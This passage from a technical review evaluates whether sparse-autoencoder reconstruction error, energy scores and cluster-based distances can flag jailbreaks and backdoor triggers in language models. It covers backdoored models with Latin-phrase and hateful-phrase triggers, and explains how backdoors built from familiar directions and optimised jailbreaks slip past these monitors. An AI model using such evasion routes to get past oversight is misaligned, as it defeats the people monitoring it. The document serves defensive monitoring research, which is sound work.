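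### Early tokens, formulaic text and giant activations

Reconstruction error depends heavily on a token's position in the text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that error in the residual stream starts near zero, rises rapidly over the first few tokens and then gradually levels off. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) also reports that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suggests that they carry more features. This is why Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens. A monitor can't do the same, because many prompts are shorter than 200 tokens. Even a score taken only at the last token will tend to be higher for a long prompt than for a short one.

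Reconstruction quality also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The dictionaries did best on mathematics problems, possibly because the text is formulaic. They did worse on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English. If squared error follows the same pattern, a threshold set on English prompts will produce more false alarms for people writing in other languages.

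Some scores divide the error by the activation's squared length, which creates another problem because the same error then gives a lower score on a longer activation. The toy dictionary leaves a squared error of 4 on both (3, 4, 2) and (100, 4, 2), but that is 14% of the first activation's squared length and only 0.04% of the second's. Transformers produce "massive activations", extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens, often the first. Gao and colleagues found that activations at the first position are generally more than ten times as long as others and have a very low normalised error.

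Delisle and Tan found the same effect in averages over whole datasets. In the middle layers they studied, a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Their dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Among released dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance was typically about twice as large outside the dominant direction as overall for Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times as large for Qwen Scope. Removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03. The ratio was already close to 1 for the original Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, so massive activations probably don't account for the predictability that Engels and colleagues found.

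An operator can drop the affected tokens or remove the dominant direction before computing a normalised score. Dropping only the first token isn't always enough: it cut the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Predicting how large an error will be is easier than predicting its direction. For the second task, Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B that predicts the whole error vector from the activation:

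e ≈ B · x + c

They call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. The fit explained between 15% and 72% of the variance on average across the vector's entries, depending on the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this average weights every entry equally, so it may differ from the share of the total error that the fit explains.

The toy dictionaries can produce both linear and nonlinear error. When the third axis is missing, the error on (x₁, x₂, x₃) is always (0, 0, x₃), which is a linear function of the activation. With all three axes and a JumpReLU threshold of 2.5, a strength of 2 leaves an error of 2 while a strength of 3 leaves none, so the error is not a linear function of the activation.

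Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of three parts: features the dictionary has not learned, a dense component that no small set of features can express, and mistakes the dictionary introduces. They think the first two account for most of the linear error and the third for most of the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error, as one would expect if their extra features were ones the smaller dictionaries had not learned.

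They also trained a new dictionary on each part of the error and found modest differences. The dictionary trained on nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. In a more direct test, they used reconstructed activations as artificial data and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with noise added to the reconstructions. The method can separate the two sources in artificial data, but nobody knows the true sources in a real model.

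A new concept would tend to end up in the nonlinear remainder, because B is fitted to ordinary data and cannot learn a direction absent from that data. The remainder also contains the dictionary's own mistakes, so monitoring could not easily use the split to isolate new concepts.

### Monitoring only the excess

Since much of the error is predictable, an operator could subtract the prediction and monitor what is left:

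excess = ‖e‖² − (a · x + c)

After fitting a and c on trusted reference data, the operator would raise an alarm when the excess is several standard deviations above zero.

As a hypothetical example of the potential gain, suppose ordinary squared errors average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and the probe explains 90% of their variance. The excess over the probe's prediction then has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.1, or about 6.3. If the limit is three standard deviations, an alarm based on the raw error requires an error 60 above the average, while one based on the excess requires an error only about 19 above the prediction.

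| Invented example | Squared error | Raw score, in standard deviations | Predicted error | Excess | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English small talk | 35 | −1.3 | 38 | −3 | −0.5 |
| French parliamentary speech | 125 | 3.3 | 120 | 5 | 0.8 |
| English small talk with a backdoor active | 65 | 0.3 | 38 | 27 | 4.3 |

The raw score raises a false alarm on the French speech and misses the backdoor. The excess score gets both right.

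But the third row is correct only if the backdoor leaves the predicted error at 38. The backdoor changes the activation, which is the probe's only input, so it could change the prediction too. If the prediction rose to 58, the excess would be 7, or 1.1 standard deviations, and there would be no alarm. The earlier toy probe, with weights (0, 0, 2), fails in this way. If an anomaly switches on the missing third feature at its usual strength of 2, the error and the prediction are both 4, so the excess is zero. At a strength of 4, the error is 16 and the prediction is 8, so the excess is 8. Subtracting the expected error therefore hides anomalies made of features that ordinary text uses but the dictionary lacks.

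An operator could instead predict the error from information that an anomaly is less likely to change, such as the token's identity, its position and the language of the prompt. This would preserve more of the anomaly's effect on the error, but it would also leave more of the ordinary variation, because token identity was a much weaker predictor beyond the first few layers. Either kind of predictor would need refitting as traffic changes.

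Engels and colleagues fitted their probe to study dictionaries and did not test whether the excess could detect anomalies. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeated the fits with dictionaries trained on medical text, but did not test this either. A first experiment could compare the raw and excess scores on the same backdoors and jailbreaks, at the same false-positive rate.

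### Does the model use what the dictionary misses?

The size of an error is also a poor guide to how much it matters to the model. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from the original as its reconstruction was. The reconstructions changed the output roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. This suggested that dictionaries systematically lose something the model needs.

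One explanation was that random changes disturb the output too little to be a fair comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random change is spread evenly over all directions, including many that barely affect the output. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested two fairer baselines. The first changed activations along the difference between two random vectors generated with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The second used the difference between two real activations. The effects of both baselines on the output were generally much closer to those of the reconstructions, and at layer 6 they were nearly equal.

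This resolves most of the original puzzle, but Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers. Both studies used the same small model, whose activations have only 768 entries, so the result may not hold for current models. Two errors of equal length can also have very different effects, which matters for monitoring. For example, Gao and colleagues found that replacing the activation at the first token harmed later predictions more than replacing it at other positions, despite the low normalised error.

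*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a stronger example from 2026, in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part, built from directions that the model's output is sensitive to, held only about 6% to 7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the matching part of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the much larger remainder. The experiment used proprietary models and has no known replication, but it shows how a small error could matter more than a large one, even though an alarm based on squared error would rank the large one higher.

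### The dictionary's training text sets the baseline

Operators can lower the background error by training a dictionary on text like their own traffic. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (some 50 million tokens). These explained 15% to 20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope dictionaries. On the 9B model, the squared error and the error vector were also less predictable than with Gemma Scope, which fits the idea that the medical dictionaries had learned many of the missing features.

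A hospital using such a dictionary would have less ordinary error and would gain less from subtracting a prediction of that error. Errors would probably be higher on non-medical questions, such as a patient asking about parking. O'Neill and colleagues built their dictionaries for interpretability and did not test them as detectors, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

Small departures from the training text can raise the error. Joseph Bloom trained a widely used set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small on passages of 128 tokens. On longer passages of the same kind of text, both the reconstruction error and the feature count rose steeply after the 128th token, especially in the early layers. An operator who set a threshold using short prompts would therefore get alarms from long ones, even if the subject and style were identical.

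Ordinary conversations with a chat model can also reconstruct badly if the dictionary was trained on the base model, the version before chat training. Many public dictionaries were trained this way. Lieberum and colleagues tested base-model dictionaries on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with dictionaries trained on the chat model, but the base-model dictionaries compared less well on unexplained variance. The researchers suspect that chat training mostly adjusts the strength of existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Those new features would raise the reconstruction error on normal conversations.

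Refusals may also reconstruct badly. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on pretraining text failed to capture refusal, while dictionaries trained on chat data succeeded. An alarm that uses a dictionary trained on pretraining text might therefore go off when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, but not when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

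## Do the scores rise on unfamiliar text and on jailbreaks?

A useful anomaly score has to rise on unusual inputs by more than it varies on ordinary ones. Two studies from 2026 test this for dictionary-based scores. Suresh and colleagues tried typing errors, unfamiliar writing styles and jailbreaks. Chen, Kur and colleagues, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained dictionaries on safe data alone and looked for harmful replies. Both groups found that their scores rose on the inputs they wanted to detect. Neither reported how well the plain reconstruction error of a whole dictionary detects a jailbreak.

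### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues merge reconstruction error and feature activity into one number:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ fᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the dictionary's median error on its own training data, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature fires. The first term is 1 when the error is typical. The second term weights each active feature by its rarity. The weight is zero for a feature that fires on half of all tokens, 2.2 for one that fires on a tenth, and 6.9 for one that fires on a thousandth. The logarithm keeps rare features from dominating the score, which they do in a T² on feature strengths.

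The weight is negative for a feature that fires on more than half of all tokens. If such a feature fires at ten times its usual strength, the energy falls even though the activation is more unusual.

In the toy case with the two-axis dictionary and s = 4, the first feature fires on half of all tokens and the second on one in a hundred. The activation (3, 4, 0) has no reconstruction error and an energy of 4 × 4.6, or 18.4. The activation (3, 4, 2) contains a direction the dictionary lacks, and its energy is 19.4. The unknown direction adds only 1 to the energy, far less than the one moderately rare feature does.

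The real score may have the same imbalance. Taken literally, the formula should give a typical training example a first term, which measures reconstruction error, near 1. The average energy on ordinary stories was 527.9, so reconstruction error would be a tiny part of the total. But it could instead be most of the total, because the paper's text describes the error as a mean over the activation's entries while its formula uses the sum. Dividing a sum over 512 entries by a median of means would give a first term of about 512. Suresh and colleagues do not report the two terms separately, so their results for the energy score can't be attributed to reconstruction error or feature activity alone.

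### Typing errors in a model that had never seen any

It is hard to find text that a large language model was not trained on, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small one, a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 with essentially no typing errors. They then added errors to a chosen share of the words by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing the capitalisation. Each token is a single character and the errors don't change the length of any word, so a change in the score can't be due to the number of tokens or the way the text is divided into them.

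At layer 6, stories with an error in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct features than the clean versions, and the count rose almost in a straight line with the share of misspelled words. The average energy rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 on the same text with errors in half the words. This is only an 8% increase, but the scores of clean stories varied little enough for it to matter. Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with the Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a common measure of a model's uncertainty:

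| Score | AUROC, errors in 20% of words | AUROC, errors in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best at both levels, though its lead over the Mahalanobis distance was modest. The two scores ranked individual stories quite differently when errors were sparse, with a correlation of −0.07 when 20% of words had errors, compared with 0.66 at 80%. Combining the scores might therefore work better than either one alone on the harder task, but the paper doesn't test any combination.

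Two checks make the result more convincing. Suresh and colleagues retrained the dictionary from three other random starts and got nearly identical distributions of energy, so the energy seems more stable than the individual features. They also set a threshold at each of the eight layers and tested whether the layers flagged the same stories. Every pair of layers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.87 and 0.98 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, they ran this check only with errors in 80% of words, where almost any layer would succeed.

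### Shakespeare scores higher than misspelled stories

The same model had never seen Shakespeare either. His text had an average energy of 600.4, higher than that of stories with an error in every second word, and a collection of more modern English poetry averaged 558.0. The dictionary activated extra features on both kinds of verse and reconstructed both less accurately. These high scores correctly flag unfamiliar text, but they would be false alarms for an operator looking for attacks, and many real anomalies might score lower.

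The score seems to reflect something about the model, not just the surface of the text. Suresh and colleagues took stories that all had errors in 80% of words, sorted them by energy into ten equal groups, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each group. The copy trained on the highest-energy group finished with a loss 2.9% lower than the copy trained on the lowest. Sorting by Mahalanobis distance gave a difference of 1.6%, and by entropy 0.1%. The model apparently learned more from high-energy stories, as one would expect if they were less familiar to it, but those stories may also just have been more varied.

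Scores for clean and corrupted text overlapped more on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of realistic size, than on the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the many typing errors in Llama's training data. Using a public dictionary for layer 19 from Goodfire, an interpretability company, they found an average score of 771.8 on clean TinyStories text and 858.9 on the same text with errors in 80% of words. They give no AUROC for this model.

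However, even familiar errors made Llama less accurate. With errors in 5% of the words in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose with the number of errors. On a version of the benchmark built to exclude questions the model may have memorised, errors in 75% of words cut accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active features by about 10%. So an alarm that goes off on a badly typed prompt might still be useful to an operator who wants to know when the model's answers are less reliable.

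### Successful and failed jailbreaks

For the jailbreak test, Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B each of 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the replies from 1 to 5. The researchers counted grades of 3 and above as successful jailbreaks, including replies that engaged with the request without saying anything plainly inappropriate. By this measure, 4,571 prompts succeeded and 5,367 failed. They then ran the layer 19 dictionary on the last token of each prompt.

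Successful jailbreaks activated more features overall than failed ones. Among the 100 features whose activity correlated most with success, the average successful prompt activated 10.2 and the average failed one 5.3. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around reference examples and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. One that used only the count of additional active features correctly classified 68.0% of the failed jailbreaks and 67.4% of the successful ones, or 67.8% overall. Labelling every prompt a failure would have been correct 54% of the time.

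An operator needs to separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests, but every prompt in this experiment is a jailbreak attempt. The results therefore don't rule out that ordinary requests activate as many features as successful jailbreaks do, which would make the count useless as an alarm. Suresh and colleagues say they aimed to understand why some jailbreaks work, not to compare adversarial prompts with benign ones.

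Another problem is that they picked the 100 features because they correlated with success, so successful prompts were bound to have a higher count. With almost 10,000 prompts, luck in the selection probably explains only part of the gap, and the features do seem related to success. But finding them required thousands of labelled jailbreaks. If the support vector machine counted these features, which is unclear from the paper, it was not a one-class detector in any useful sense.

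This objection does not apply to the higher overall feature count, but that increase could have an ordinary cause. By the last token of the prompt, the model may already be preparing either a short refusal or a long, detailed answer. Preparing the detailed answer could require more features, even if the request were harmless. The paper does not report reconstruction error or energy for the jailbreaks, so this test does not measure the signal that a missing direction would produce.

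The dictionary may also have learned features for these attacks in training, because Goodfire trained it on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Suresh and colleagues do not count the jailbreak attempts in that dataset. Such features could account for part of the higher count.

Suresh and colleagues used the layer 19 features to make Llama more resistant to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned it so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths close to the average for failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%. MMLU accuracy dropped by only 0.09%, and refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. This is good evidence that the features carry information about whether the model will comply, but it isn't evidence that the internal state is anomalous, because training a model to imitate its own refusals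 should produce refusals whether or not the state is anomalous.

### A dictionary trained only on safe data

Chen and colleagues come closer to the original idea of training a dictionary without any successful attacks. For each of six chat models, they trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on about 206,000 activations from safe exchanges. These exchanges include mathematics, programming, general instructions, the harmless parts of two safety benchmarks, and the model's own refusals of attacks. Suresh and colleagues trained on 650 million tokens for their much smaller model.

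Each activation comes from the last token of the model's reply, so the detector can't stop a reply before it begins. The activation reflects both the prompt and the harmful text the model has just written in response.

The method relies on local sparsity, Chen and colleagues' term for the tendency of similar exchanges to use the same small subset of a dictionary's thousands of features. They grouped Llama 3 8B's safe activations into clusters and measured how many principal components were needed to capture 90% of the variance in feature strengths. The whole set needed 72, while the median cluster needed only 22 when the analysis was restricted to the features that fire most often there. A detector that compares an input with its own cluster therefore has far fewer quantities to estimate than one that treats all safe data as a single group.

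Both scores start with the feature strengths f of every safe activation, grouped into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster average. A new activation is also assigned to its nearest cluster, c.

The first score is the centroid distance. The developer counts how often each feature fires on all the safe data and keeps only the most frequent, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model. The score adds up how far each kept feature is from its average μ in the cluster:

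centroid distance = Σ |fⱼ − μⱼ|, over the kept features j

The second score is a local reconstruction residual. For each cluster, the developer learns a mask that switches off all but the few dictionary features needed to rebuild that cluster's safe activations. On four of the six models, the developer also fits a small correction to the encoder and decoder for each cluster. The score is the length of what the local dictionary fails to rebuild:

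local residual = ‖x − x̂_c‖

where x̂_c is the reconstruction by cluster c's version of the dictionary. In the reported results, Chen and colleagues also rescale the residual using its usual spread on safe data, which makes it a relative of the weighted error.

In the toy case, the two local scores that clustering adds both detect an unusual combination of familiar features, which plain reconstruction error cannot. Suppose safe activations are either (3, 0, 0) or (0, 4, 0), which gives two clusters. The new combination (3, 4, 0) has no error under the two-axis dictionary, and its diagonal Mahalanobis distance is the same as that of the safe activations. The nearest centroid is (0, 4, 0), at a distance of 3. If that cluster's mask keeps only the second feature, the local dictionary reconstructs the activation as (0, 4, 0), leaving a residual that is also 3.

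The centroid distance discards rare features and measures how strongly common ones fire, whereas the energy score and the unseen-feature count rise when rare or new features fire. Chen and colleagues found that safe and unsafe replies within a cluster activated nearly the same kept features, with a median overlap of at least 94%, and differed mainly in how strongly those features fired. Because the comparison leaves out all the rare features, it can't show that they carry no signal.

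### Results on six models

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of unsafe material: requests for harmful content, hateful language, and jailbreaks produced by eight attack methods. The table averages the results over all three. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of unsafe replies detected when the threshold flags 5% of safe ones. Only the supervised probe was trained on unsafe examples.

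| Model | Centroid distance | Local residual | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914, 67.5% | 0.896, 68.5% | 0.892, 45.8% | 0.993, 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937, 45.7% | 0.912, 45.0% | 0.913, 40.9% | 0.972, 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915, 42.9% | 0.917, 58.1% | 0.914, 45.8% | 0.993, 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900, 53.5% | 0.919, 71.9% | 0.843, 42.1% | 0.990, 94.8% |
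| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856, 26.4% | 0.904, 64.2% | 0.901, 64.1% | 0.983, 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762, 28.7% | 0.794, 35.9% | 0.756, 26.4% | 0.982, 87.6% |

The local residual and the Mahalanobis distance have AUROCs within 0.004 of each other on four of the six models, but their detection rates differ more. On Ministral, the residual detected 68.5% of unsafe replies and the Mahalanobis distance 45.8%, although their AUROCs were almost equal. The probe does best on every model, and its advantage looks much larger at a fixed false-positive rate than in AUROC. On Llama 3, the best dictionary score missed more than half of the unsafe replies at a threshold where the probe missed about a tenth.

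Among detectors trained without unsafe examples, a Gaussian mixture had the highest AUROC on Qwen3 (0.942) and GPT-oss (0.925). It models safe activations as several overlapping clusters and uses no dictionary.

These figures probably overstate how well the detectors without labels would work in practice, because Chen and colleagues chose the detectors' settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. A developer who had none could easily choose badly. With 100 clusters on Qwen3, the centroid distance had an AUROC of 0.378 when it kept 50 features and 0.915 when it kept 200 or more. On GPT-oss, it did better with 50 features (0.875) than with 200 or more (0.748). Moving from layer 25 to layer 24 of Llama 3 also lowered its AUROC on the jailbreaks alone from 0.956 to 0.799, although the researchers had tuned the other settings for layer 25.

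### How much of this is reconstruction error?

The local residual comes closest in this study to testing dictionary reconstruction error. Unlike the plain error, it masks features by cluster, corrects the dictionary by cluster, and rescales the error. Chen and colleagues vary some of these choices, but their ablations do not include the plain error of the full dictionary.

The researchers also report results without the cluster-by-cluster correction. On Llama 3, removing it lowered the residual's AUROC by 0.096, to about 0.816, well below the Mahalanobis distance's 0.913. The losses were 0.062 on Ministral, 0.051 on Gemma and 0.046 on Qwen3, and the uncorrected residual fell behind the Mahalanobis distance on all three. The correction made detection worse on GPT-oss, so the researchers left it out for that model, and they also left it out for Qwen2. On most of these models, then, an error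 computed with the original dictionary was a weaker signal than the Mahalanobis distance, even after masking. The full dictionary's error could be better or worse than the masked one, because masking removes both useful features and features that help rebuild anomalies.

The researchers did test the centroid distance without the mask. Removing it made little difference on four models but lowered performance by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, the two largest. A theorem in the paper supports the general approach by bounding the error in estimating the safe clusters. The number of safe examples needed to find the right mask grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. The theorem does not show that unsafe replies will be far from those clusters.

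### Harmless replies from a new domain

The safe replies in the results above came from the same sources as the dictionary's training data. Chen and colleagues also added about 54,000 harmless examples from two sources that the detector was not trained on: HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and the helpful conversations from a collection of assistant dialogues.

Across the six models, the AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 for the centroid distance and to between 0.31 and 0.48 for the local residual, which was worse than guessing on every model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe replies, the centroid distance flagged 12% of the new harmless replies on GPT-oss, 73% on Ministral and 92% on Qwen2.

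At the same threshold, it caught between 0% and 30% of the unsafe replies, well below the rates in the table. One possible reason is that the table weights the three kinds of unsafe material equally, while this test pools them, so the largest kind has the most effect on the result.

Chen and colleagues can repair much of the damage with labels. Unsafe replies and new harmless replies were both unfamiliar, but they landed in different places. On every model, half of the unsafe replies fell into between two and nine clusters, half of the new harmless ones fell into between one and three, and the two groups of clusters did not overlap. The repair gives each cluster its own scale and offset,

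corrected score = a_c · score + b_c

and fits them on 1% of the unsafe data, 1% of the new harmless data and half of the familiar safe data. This raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99. With only about ten labelled examples of each unfamiliar kind, the local residual reached 0.65 to 0.82.

After this step, however, the detector is no longer one-class, because it uses one per cent of the unsafe data, or roughly 3,100 examples. The harmless test examples also came from the same two sources as those used for the repair, so a third unfamiliar domain could cause false alarms again.

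The detector also failed against a stronger jailbreak. Chen and colleagues used an attack that adjusts its prompt until the model stops refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2, and the centroid distance flagged none of the 100 attempts. The attack was not designed to lower the anomaly score. An attacker who tried to lower it would presumably evade the detector at least as easily, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the detector is robust to such an attacker.

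### Rebuilding safety judgements instead of activations

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures for reconstruction error with a different detector in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. For three models that accept images as well as text, they trained a linear classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe, using 100 pairs of safe and openly unsafe inputs. Each new input produces a short list of probabilities, one per layer. An ordinary dense autoencoder, trained on the lists from 320 safe inputs, reconstructs this list, and the squared error is the anomaly score.

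The average AUROC over six kinds of jailbreak was 0.982, 0.984 and 0.971 on the three models, although neither the classifiers nor the autoencoder had been trained on jailbreaks. Averaged by layer, the estimated probability of danger was lower for jailbreaks than for openly unsafe requests but higher than for safe inputs, which may explain the high AUROC. An attack optimised to change the model's final output apparently left traces in the middle layers.

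This detector is only partly comparable with a dictionary, because its classifiers have already used labelled unsafe inputs to learn which direction matters in each layer, and they discard everything else. The autoencoder only has to detect whether a few dozen probabilities form a normal pattern.

An October 2025 version of the study, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports results without the classifiers. When the autoencoder had to rebuild the raw activations of all layers together, its average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, meaning it usually rebuilt jailbreaks better than safe inputs. With only 320 training examples and such long inputs, the autoencoder could hardly have learned what normal activations look like. The safe inputs in the test also came from a different collection than those in training,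 so they may have been as unfamiliar as the attacks. The full detector's average AUROC also varied with the source of the safe inputs, from 0.9999 on all three models with one benchmark to between 0.968 and 0.982 with another.

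## Do internal anomaly scores flag backdoor triggers?

Backdoors seem to be the kind of anomaly that reconstruction error is best suited to detect. A dictionary trained on the original model had no examples of the behaviour that fine-tuning added, so if the fine-tuned model represents the trigger with a new direction, the error should rise on triggered inputs.

But fine-tuning can also build a backdoor from directions the model already has. In the toy case, suppose a trigger changes the activation from (3, 4, 0) to (5, 4, 0). The two-axis dictionary reconstructs the new activation without error, yet the change could affect the model's behaviour as much as a new direction would.

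Some evidence supports this kind of reuse. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) study Gaperon, a family of English and French models deliberately trained to switch language after certain Latin phrases. They cite work by Lasnier and colleagues, who found that the phrases redirect components the models already use for ordinary French and German. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found features in a public dictionary for Qwen3 8B that several backdoors share. One of these backdoors makes the model misjudge sentiment, and suppressing a single shared feature cut its success rate by 96%. Much of that backdoor's effect therefore seems to depend on a direction already in the dictionary. For a backdoor inserted by editing the model's weights directly, the most effective shared feature cut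 the success rate by only 42%.

A dictionary trained on the original model may have higher background error on the fine-tuned model. Training a new dictionary on the fine-tuned model avoids this, but if the training text contains the trigger, the new dictionary may learn to reconstruct it.

### The nearest tests of reconstruction

None of the studies discussed here compares dictionary reconstruction error on triggered inputs with the error on ordinary ones. Two results come close.

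Antoun and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries on text with the triggers removed. They then gave the 8-billion-parameter model triggered prompts while replacing its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. In two analyses at layer 15, the model switched to French on only 16% of prompts and to German on none, although the triggers normally work up to 99% of the time. Some of the information the backdoor needed was missing from the reconstructions and must therefore have been in the reconstruction error.

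The loss of the switch to French or German is weak evidence that reconstruction error would flag backdoor triggers. Some dictionaries trained on text that contained the triggers also stopped the switch, so unfamiliarity with the triggers can't be the only cause. At layer 26, dictionaries trained without the triggers preserved the switch to French on 75% of prompts and to German on 92%. A small error can also remove a behaviour, so the loss of the switch doesn't show that the error was unusually large.

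Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested a reconstruction score on language-model triggers in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They used a variational autoencoder, a dense network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, rather than a dictionary. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer with a hateful phrase whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. In a harder version, the trigger was that the user was a software engineer, which Gemma had to infer from a short biography. The detectors needed trusted examples but no labelled triggers or clean copy of the model. The table gives their AUROCs.

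| Trigger and model | Fine-tuning examples | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.544 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.956 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.455 | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.454 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

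The autoencoder detected the tag trigger well once the model had thoroughly learned to respond to it. It did worse than guessing on the software-engineer trigger, even though that backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, and the model probably represents the user's job with ordinary directions, which may be why both activation-based scores in the table failed. A sparse dictionary would face the same difficulty, though it might do better or worse than a dense autoencoder.

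### Functional attribution

The last column of the table is Keenan and colleagues' own method, which does not use activations. It tests whether the model's output on a new input depends on its parameters in the same way as its outputs on trusted examples do. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many slightly altered copies of the model, with parameters close to the trained ones.
2. On each copy, measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, treating the original model's own output as the correct answer.
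3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average is a sign of an anomaly.

Suppose the loss on a trusted example changes by +1, −1 and 0 across three altered copies. If the loss on an ordinary input changes by +2, −2 and 0, its changes have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted example. If the loss on a triggered input changes by +1, +1 and −2, the correlation is 0.

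The method should work because a hidden backdoor must leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it has to rely mostly on parameter changes that barely affect ordinary inputs. Altering the model in those directions changes the loss on triggered inputs but not on trusted ones. Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to analyse fully. They ranked directions in parameter space by how much they affect the loss on trusted data. Capturing 90% of the gradient energy took the top 208 directions for clean images and the top 1,605 for backdoored images.

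Functional attribution comes closer than an activation score to Christiano's idea of a "reason" for an output, since it compares how outputs depend on the model's parameters. It also separated different behaviours in models trained to answer by a faulty rule. But it requires repeated forward passes and gradient computations, whereas most activation scores need a single forward pass. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor with a low threshold on every input and using functional attribution only to check what it flags. Any triggered input the monitor misses would then never reach the better detector, and the Mahalanobis distance would miss many inputs containing the software-engineer trigger.

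### Features that recognise a trigger

Dictionaries do much better when researchers can use known triggers to pick out the relevant features. Antoun and colleagues tested whether single features fire on the last token of the Latin phrase but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its firings that are on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers on which it fires). They needed labelled triggers to pick the features, but not a clean model.

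At layer 15 of the larger model, the best features for both French and German reached an F1 of 1.000 when triggered examples made up about 1% of the dictionary's training data. They reached 0.946 at about 0.02%, and 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German with no triggered examples. These are the best results from many dictionaries. At about 0.02%, the median F1 for French was only 0.324, so an operator who trained a single dictionary could easily have ended up without a good trigger feature.

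Features that recognised a trigger did not always control the backdoor. For the French backdoor, the best layer 15 features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.000. Switching off the selected features in one residual-stream dictionary reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Doing the same in the attention or MLP output reduced it by at most two percentage points.

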